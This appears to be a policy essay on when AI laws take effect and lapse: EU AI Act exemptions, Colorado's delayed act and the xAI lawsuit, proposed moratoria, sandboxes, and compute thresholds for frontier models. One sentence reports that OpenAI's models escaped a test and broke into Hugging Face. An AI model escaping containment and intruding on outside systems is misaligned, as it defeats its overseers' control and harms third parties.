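A high-risk system that reaches the EU market before the date its rules take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a supplier that sells one unit in time can keep selling identical units indefinitely with no extra duties.

Suppose two companies sell similar recruitment software, one launched in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The second company must meet every high-risk duty, but the first is exempt from them until it significantly changes its product. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to launch exempt systems, so it will still affect the market after the duties begin.

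The case for an exemption is that a supplier should not have to rebuild a product it sold lawfully. That is persuasive for a machine bolted to a factory floor, but less persuasive for software, which is easier to change. If the exemption ends when a system is significantly redesigned, some suppliers may put off improvements to keep it. Frequent updates may also bring many systems under the act fairly soon, depending on how strictly authorities interpret "significant".

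Elsewhere in the same act, lawmakers set final compliance dates. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes, and AI components of the EU's large shared IT systems must comply by 31 December 2030. Companies whose image, audio, video or text generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 got four extra months, until 2 December, to mark their output as artificial. A similar final date for private high-risk systems would have ended the exemption without requiring immediate compliance.

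### Colorado's three start dates

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and it required users to assess the systems' impact. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the governor and other leaders called for changes as soon as the law passed, but two attempts to rewrite it failed. Legislators could agree only on a delay, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

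As that date approached, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge paused both the case and enforcement of the law. Lawyers describe the order differently. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* describes it as stopping the state from enforcing the law, while Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the law against xAI.

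The legislature then replaced the law within two weeks. Sponsors introduced the new bill on 1 May, the Senate gave it final approval by 34 votes to 1 on 12 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it two days later, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records. The new duties begin on 1 January 2027. They are lighter:

- Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about the intended uses, known limits and kinds of training data.
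- Companies must tell people when such a system will materially influence an important decision about them.
- After an unfavourable decision, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role.
- The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the 2024 duties in the same section that enacts their replacements. Only a few provisions took effect on signing, so on a plain reading the repeal, like the new duties, waits until 1 January 2027. The 2024 duties would then still have come into force on 30 June 2026, for six months.

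In practice, nobody treated the duties in Colorado's 2024 AI act as in force. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, said he would not do so that summer. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the act "never implemented". But Colorado's general rule on repeals preserves penalties that people have already incurred, so a company that ignored the duties still faces a very small risk. The legislature could have removed that risk with one sentence: "Nobody owes a duty under the 2024 act for any period before 1 January 2027."

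Existing law covers some of the same harm. Colorado's anti-discrimination and consumer-protection statutes applied throughout, and the new law preserves them. Federal law also requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit. As in Europe, the main loss was the duty to look for bias before it harms anyone, though Colorado has cancelled that duty and the EU has only postponed it.

### Rules due on the day the duties begin

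Colorado's new law repeated, on a smaller scale, the problem that had delayed the EU. It orders the attorney general to issue rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the same day companies must start to comply. The Colorado Attorney General's Office took comments on its draft from 11 August to 26 October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that the final rules would appear only shortly before they applied, and asked for at least twelve months after publication.

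The attorney general's office instead said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objects that this statement does not bind future decisions. The objection is somewhat reasonable, since Attorney General Phil Weiser leaves office in January 2027. But another twelve months would have meant a fourth start date for duties that Colorado first enacted in 2024, and much of the new law, such as the basic notice to consumers, is clear enough to follow without rules. Staged dates, which Crenshaw also suggests, would have addressed the complaint with less harm to consumers.

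The law also appears to contain a numbering error. The provisions that took effect on signing include section 6-1-1706(6), which concerns joining parties to a lawsuit. The attorney general's general power to make rules, including rules on when a system "materially influences" a decision, is in section 6-1-1706(5). Read literally, the law delays that power until 1 January 2027, after the office has drafted the rules that depend on it. A court might well overlook the error, but a company could use it to challenge the rules. Late amendments often renumber a bill, so someone should check every cross-reference in the commencement clause after the final amendment.

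Until 2030, the Colorado law requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if a correction seems possible and the company did not break the law knowingly or repeatedly. To learn how this works, the legislature required an annual report, from January 2028, on the number of corrections offered and missed. But the reporting duty is in the subsection that expires on 1 January 2030. The reports will therefore stop after two, just when it would become possible to compare enforcement with and without the correction period.

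The litigation also hasn't ended. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction after the state finishes its rules for the old law or any replacement. If the rules are final on 31 December, that period runs until 28 January 2027, four weeks after the duties begin.

### Barring states from enforcing AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The ban would have exempted laws that treat AI like other technology. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, and a last-minute compromise would have cut it to five years, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to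 1 to remove the ban.

Opponents mainly objected that the bill did not replace the state laws, so a coverage gap would have opened on its first day. Under the House text, Colorado could not have enforced its 2024 duties until the summer of 2035, and Congress had no federal rule on discrimination by AI ready to apply in the meantime. The spaceflight moratorium lets the regulator act after a death or serious injury, but the House text had no such exception.

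Supporters reply that a company selling the same system nationwide cannot follow dozens of different laws. Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of Colorado's new law with California's rules on automated decisions, which also begin on 1 January 2027, shows what this can mean:

| Question | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisations? | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue | Any size, including non-profits |
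| Which systems? | Those that substantially replace human judgment | Those that materially influence a decision |
| Which decisions? | Jobs, housing, education, lending and health care | The same, plus insurance and essential public services |
| What must people get? | A detailed notice in advance, and usually a way to opt out or appeal | A short notice in advance, and a fuller explanation after an unfavourable decision |

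Some software ranks job applicants for a recruiter who studies each application and makes the final choice. California's rules would probably not apply to it, because the recruiter has the knowledge and authority to decide and does the deciding. Colorado's probably would, because the ranking affects the outcome. An employer operating in both states has the extra work of analysing the same tool twice, but the rules do not conflict, and the employer can obey both by meeting the stricter one on each point. The supporters' argument would be strongest where one state required what another forbade.

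While a moratorium runs, people who want no AI rules have little reason to help write a federal law, because they can simply wait, as opponents of message scanning could. A different clause would reverse this incentive: "A state may not enforce a law on a subject once a federal rule on that subject is in force." State laws would stay enforceable until a federal rule replaced them, so companies would have to comply with differing laws for longer, but that would give them a reason to ask Congress for a national rule.

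After the Senate vote, the administration turned to methods with no end date. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the Colorado case to a December 2025 executive order, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and to the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026. The framework recommended that Congress override burdensome state laws with a national standard. It set no date for states to regain their powers.

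The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, has since proposed a policy statement. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the statement suggests that federal law may override even Colorado's narrower act. A proposed statement does not by itself suspend a state law, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan still expected both states' rules to start on time.

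A court ruling against a state AI law could affect coverage more than a moratorium would. State laws become enforceable again when a moratorium ends, but a ruling that federal law or the Constitution forbids a state law lasts until a court or Congress changes it. A court can also strike down a law without considering what will cover the conduct afterwards, because its task is to decide whether the law is valid.

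### Expiry dates and sandboxes

Utah is one of the few states to have put an end date on an AI law. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created a state AI office and a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company gets relief from some rules. The act was due to expire on 1 May 2025, a year after it took effect, but before then the legislature postponed the expiry to July 2027.

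A sandbox needs an end date for the scheme and one for each trial. Under Utah's 2024 act, a company could get relief for 12 months and extend it once for another 12. A trial that begins a few months before the scheme expires could therefore outlast the law that authorised it. A transition clause should specify whether the relief continues to the end of the trial. Otherwise, the company could suddenly be breaking a rule with a product it was testing under official supervision.

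Texas avoids a gap in its rules because its AI law, in force since January 2026, has no expiry date. Companies can stay in its sandbox for up to 36 months. The EU AI Act protects companies in a sandbox from fines under the act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage they cause. Outside sandboxes, real-world tests of high-risk systems can last six months and be extended once for another six. Member states now have until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, four months before the Annex III duties begin, so companies may have very little time to use one to prepare.

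The AI Act also gives the Commission temporary powers to update parts of the law. The powers last five years. Nine months before they end, the Commission must report on how it has used them. They then renew for another five years, with no new law needed to prevent a gap, unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. If either institution revokes the powers, updates the Commission has already made stay valid. For the first group of powers, which began on 1 August 2024, the report is due around the start of November 2028 and any objection by about May 2029.

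China's interim rules on generative AI, by contrast, have no end date. Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. They require companies offering such services to the public to use lawful training data and label generated images and video. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. The word "interim" suggests that companies should expect changes, but without an end date the measures cannot lapse by accident, and the authorities have no deadline for reviewing them.

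### A worked example: three years of incident reports

A hypothetical law requires AI developers to report serious incidents, such as a death, the theft of a model or a system escaping its operators' control, to a federal agency within 15 days. The following timing can work with any rule for deciding which developers must report. The president signs the law on 1 February 2027, and the agency can hire staff and write rules from that day.

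| Date | What has to happen | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | The agency publishes a reporting form | Developers use a short form printed in the law |
| 1 July 2027 | The duty to report begins, for old models as well as new ones | Only a new law can delay the start |
| 1 September 2028 | The agency publishes the first year's figures | Congress's auditor takes the data and publishes them |
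| 1 January 2029 | The auditor evaluates the law | The agency gives the committees its data, and the later dates stand |
| 1 July 2029 | The agency publishes a draft successor and its reading of the fallback law | The committees start from the existing text |
| 1 October 2029 | The committees vote on a successor | Any member can bring a plain renewal to the floor |
| 1 April 2030 | Both chambers have passed a successor | The agency warns developers that the extension is likely |
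| 30 June 2030 | The three years end and the successor takes over | The law continues once, for 12 months |
| 30 June 2031 | The extension ends | The law lapses and the transition clause applies |

The law includes a reporting form because of experience in the EU and Colorado. The form covers what happened, when, which system was involved, who was harmed and what the developer has done since. The agency can improve the form, but the duty to report applies even if the agency is late. Old models need no exemption because reporting an incident does not require redesigning a product.

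The auditor can test the law by taking incidents that became public in other ways, through journalists, courts or researchers, and checking how many had already been reported to the agency. Counting reports is not enough, since a low number could mean that there were few incidents or that developers kept quiet. If the agency had received reports of 9 out of 12 such incidents, the law is catching most of them. If it had received only 2, Congress should change the duty or its enforcement before renewing the law.

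The extension borrows from the EU's approach, but letting one chamber of Congress block the renewal would probably be unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha*, so the example writes a single extension into the original statute. The law can therefore last four years unless Congress acts sooner, and its sponsors should say so when they describe it as a three-year law. An automatic extension suits this measure because an unnecessary year of reporting would only mean some extra paperwork for developers.

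The end dates also meet the tests for a renewal calendar. The first falls almost 18 months into a Congress and three months before the budget year ends. If that Congress does not pass a renewal, the next one has nearly six months to do so before the final lapse.

The transition clause then covers what is unfinished:

- **30 July 2031:** the last day to report incidents that developers discovered before the lapse.
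- **31 December 2031:** the agency finishes its open investigations, with its old powers to demand documents.
- **30 June 2032:** the agency publishes its last figures, a year after the duty to report has ended.
- **No end date:** limits on disclosing the reports last as long as the government holds them, and so does the rule that nobody can use a report as an admission of fault.

The fallback law is the most important choice in the example. While the federal law is in force, a developer that files a federal report also satisfies any state duty to report the same incident. If the federal law lapses, those state duties apply in full again from 1 July 2031. California's 2025 law, for instance, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If Congress had cancelled such laws instead of suspending them, a lapse would leave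 no reporting duty anywhere.

If everyone misses every deadline, developers still begin reporting in July 2027, on the statutory form. The auditor publishes the figures, the committees receive the data without an evaluation, and the law runs until June 2031. The country then has four years of reports, some state duties and no national law to replace the expired one. That is a poor result, but developers know throughout which rules apply to them, and the agency still learns of incidents in the law's last week.

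## Keeping computing-power thresholds from going out of date

The incident-reporting law in that example still needs a rule for deciding which developers must report. Lawmakers often use a compute threshold, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

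Neither threshold has an end date, but both work like temporary measures because the number stays the same while training changes. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given ability, so models of a kind the law once covered fall below the threshold. Larger budgets push other models above it. The 56-bit limit on American encryption exports went out of date in a similar way.

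### How quickly an ability drops below the line

Suppose a model with a certain ability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, and the amount needed falls by a factor *a* each year. After *t* years it takes C₀/*a*ᵗ. Setting that equal to the threshold T and solving for *t* gives the time until such a model drops below the line:

*t* = ln(C₀/T) / ln(*a*)

If the ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the threshold is 10²⁵ and *a* is 3, the answer is 2.303/1.099, or about 2.1 years.

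The factor of 3 reflects older research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the fall at roughly three to four times a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is higher, with a best guess of 10 and an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to advanced AI development, calculated the rate at many levels of ability. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a median of 16 and a weighted average of 60.

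| Yearly fall in the compute needed (*a*) | Source | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | Older estimates | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 16 times | MIRI's median | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's best guess includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions, which most older estimates don't fully capture. All the estimates rely on a small number of models, and often on outsiders' guesses about how much compute a company used. Developers can also tune a model for the tests researchers use to compare abilities, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's author accepts that one of his earlier estimates may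 have been several times too high.

The formula also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally, which may be wrong. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in small runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. If that pattern holds for bigger models, developers with modest budgets gain less from each improvement, and the compute needed for a given ability would take longer to fall below the threshold than the table suggests.

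Even so, lawmakers have little more than three years under the slowest estimate. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) quotes an outside estimate that training it took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the EU threshold. The EU's duties for models above that threshold began in August 2025. By then, training a model as good as GPT-4 would have taken about a sixth of the threshold amount if *a* was 3, and less than a hundredth if *a* was 10.

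### More models above the line

Growing budgets have the opposite effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. Its median forecast is about 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a high estimate of 306. The median forecast for models above 10²⁶ FLOP is 81 by the end of 2028. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so even the 2024 count relies on estimates.

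Spending on compute is still rising quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though this spending covers running models as well as training them. If a smaller developer's largest training run grew fourfold each year from 10²⁴ FLOP, it would cross the EU threshold after 20 months.

The computing power used to train frontier AI models rose sharply in less than two years. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10²⁵ FLOP as being at the frontier and 10²⁶ as above it. By late November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at around 10²⁷ (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

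Sacks was criticising a draft federal safety bill, written by Anthropic, that would set its threshold at 10²⁵. He warned that such a low threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing in October that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

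The forecasts support Sacks on the number of models, but "small" could mislead. Even if *a* is only 3, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today is about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years ago, which is more computing power than outside estimates give for GPT-4 or Google's Gemini 1.5. A start-up that crossed the threshold would be far behind the leading companies but would still have a model that matched or beat the best of early 2024.

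Whether that should bring legal duties depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers want warning of abilities that nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If they are worried about a known ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as it takes less computing power to train a model with that ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for lowering thresholds for the second reason. Sacks wants duties confined to companies at the true frontier. Because they disagree about which companies the law should cover, a better estimate of *a* would not settle the dispute.

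### What a count of training compute misses

Some methods add ability without adding much to the count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses three:

- **Distillation.** A developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the smaller model kept 97 percent of the original's abilities for 3 percent of its training compute.
- **Fine-tuning.** A developer trains an existing model further on a special task, typically with less than 1 percent of the compute used in its main training.
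- **More computation in use.** A model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best, long after training has ended.

SB 53 addresses part of this problem by counting the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and other changes to an earlier model. On a plain reading, it does not count the compute that went into a larger model whose answers the developer used for distillation, or the compute used to run a model. Counting the compute used to run a model would not solve the problem for long. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a threshold based on the compute needed to run a highly capable model would also erode, because better methods reduce that amount too.

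### Who can move the line

The three best-known laws give the job of updating to different people.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who can change it | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Legislature, after advice from a state department | The legislature |
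| Deadline | None | Advice due by 1 January 2027, then every year | None for changing the line |
| Progress | Review on the Commission's list for 2026 | Comments closed in June 2026 | Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

**European Union.** The European Parliament and the Council gave the Commission the strongest of these powers. The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does so by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission can also make exceptions for individual models without changing the threshold. A company whose model exceeds 10²⁵ can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it.

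The weak point is that the Commission decides when an update is necessary. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the wider criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to making one, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The rules for model providers became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

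**California.** The state's Department of Technology recommends changes and the Legislature decides. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and it has the heaviest duties. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, listed no report filed by August 2026.

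Suppose the first report arrives on time and recommends a new threshold. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. If *a* is 10, the computing power needed for a given ability will have fallen tenfold between the recommendation and the change in law. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

California has twice considered stronger powers. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Early drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general revise the definitions directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Lawmakers replaced that power with the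 yearly report, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. The same round of amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

There is a fair argument for the weaker version. SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so companies should be able to tell from the statute whether it applies to them. It is also reasonable for an elected body to decide which companies a state regulates. But under this version the Legislature has to pass a new law every time training methods change, and if it does nothing, the old threshold stays in force.

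Political conditions for a change are better than usual. After OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, a report Newsom had commissioned recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). If the Legislature adopted that recommendation, the 10²⁶ threshold would matter less, because some duties would apply below it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with lawmakers on the recommendations starting in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

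New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The bill the legislature originally passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which addressed one of the loopholes above. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act and can make rules under it, but the threshold is in the statute, so changing it appears to require another bill.

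Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Copying a threshold lets companies do one calculation for several states, but it also means those states' laws go out of date together. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

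### Two federal thresholds that ended early

The US government has used the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold twice and dropped it both times. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They had to describe their training, say who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and share safety test results. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because smaller models of that kind might still be dangerous.

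These thresholds were interim, to apply only until the department defined its own. In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later ordered agencies to review what they had done under it. No federal requirement has replaced the reporting duty. The Governor of California describes the federal approach since then as mainly voluntary.

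SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, more than eleven months after the revocation. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the order but requires different disclosures. Under the California law, companies must report serious safety incidents and publish information about their models, and large developers must also publish their safety plans. The order had required companies to tell the federal government about a model before its training was complete. By most outside estimates, released models first exceeded 10²⁶ in early 2025, just as that requirement ended.

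The other measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, restricted exports. The Biden administration issued it as an interim final rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, with broad exceptions for 18 close allies and limits on how many chips many other countries could buy. It also controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, unless their developers had published the weights.

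The rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the best model with published weights, since a foreign buyer could download the better one for free. Unlike the other thresholds in this section, its threshold would have risen as published models improved, without any official having to act.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with countries in the middle group, and it promised a replacement. The same day, it issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and on stopping chips from being diverted to China. The older chip controls on China and certain other countries continued to apply.

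Companies fell back on narrower chip rules they already knew, but the announcement left no equivalent control for model weights. The gap was in the coverage the drafters had intended, as with the gain-of-function policy withdrawn a day before it was due to begin. Both federal measures ended because a new administration disagreed with them, and a better way of updating the threshold would not have kept either in force.

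### Other ways to decide who is covered

SB 53 gives the Department of Technology criteria for judging a definition, and they are good criteria for any trigger. Developers should be able to work out early whether the definition applies to them, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the answer.

| Trigger | Can a developer tell before training? | Can outsiders check? | Main weakness |
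|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | With difficulty, because few companies publish the figure | Better methods and distillation |
| Cost of training | Roughly | Only with access to accounts | Cheaper chips reduce the cost of the same model |
| Company revenue | Yes | Easily, if the company publishes accounts | Misses well-funded companies with few sales |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | No | Only with access to the model | Results come late and may miss an ability |

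SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a spending threshold, and the California Assembly defended it by saying it covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. A dollar threshold is easy to explain, but it goes out of date faster than a compute threshold if the aim is to track a particular ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of *a* = 3 each year, and chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, the cost of the ability falls by a factor of 4.2 each year. It would drop from $1 billion to $100 million in 1.6 years, compared with 2.1 years if computation per dollar stayed the same.

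A revenue threshold works better alongside a computing-power threshold than in place of one. It spares universities and small firms the heaviest duties, which addresses much of Sacks's concern. Under SB 53, though, a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold almost nothing would avoid those duties, however powerful its model.

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring its danger. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the relation between compute and risk is so uncertain that fixed thresholds are "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is strong if compute alone triggers a duty. But testing every model would be very expensive, so somebody has to decide which ones to test. A test of a finished model also comes too late to affect how the developer secured it during training.

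The best argument for keeping compute thresholds in the law is that compute is an objective quantity that lets officials act before dangerous abilities emerge. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds on this ground, on the condition that regulators can revise the number quickly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* considers compute most useful as a first filter for finding models that need closer review. Errors are tolerable in that role. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to run a test, and regulators can still bring a dangerous model below it under the law if they have the power to designate it. The AI Act provides ways to correct both kinds of error.

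### Writing a threshold that keeps up

A drafter can meet both aims with two lines. For the incident-reporting law, they could work like this:

1. **A line for the newest models.** It stands at a tenth of the largest training run that any developer has reported. The agency publishes the figure each October and it applies from January, so developers can plan. If the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP, the line is 10²⁶. A model that was above the line at release stays covered when the line rises.
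2. **A line for known dangers.** It starts at 10²⁵ and halves every year unless the agency publishes a different figure with reasons. A developer above it has only to run a standard set of tests and send in the results. Full reporting duties follow if a test finds a listed ability.
3. **Exceptions both ways.** The agency can cover a named model below either line or release one above it, and must publish its reasons.

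*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests that a threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover a manageable number of models. Its median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year through 2028 will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, while the number above a fixed threshold keeps rising. However, a relative threshold depends on honest reports from the leading developers, so the agency needs the power to check them.

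Halving the second threshold each year matches the slowest rate in Epoch AI's range. After three years it would be 1.25 × 10²⁴, still too high if *a* is really 10, but much closer than a threshold that had not changed. It would also cover many small developers, so the duty attached to it has to be light. The default matters more than the exact rate. Under the AI Act and SB 53, the threshold stays the same if officials do nothing. Here it keeps falling if they do nothing, and an agency that thinks it has fallen too far has to say so publicly.

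Compute may eventually stop working as a filter. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The law's auditor can watch for this by recording how much compute was used to train the model involved in each serious incident. If most incidents start to involve models below both thresholds, the legislature should replace compute as the trigger, because lowering the thresholds again would mostly add developers who have done nothing dangerous.
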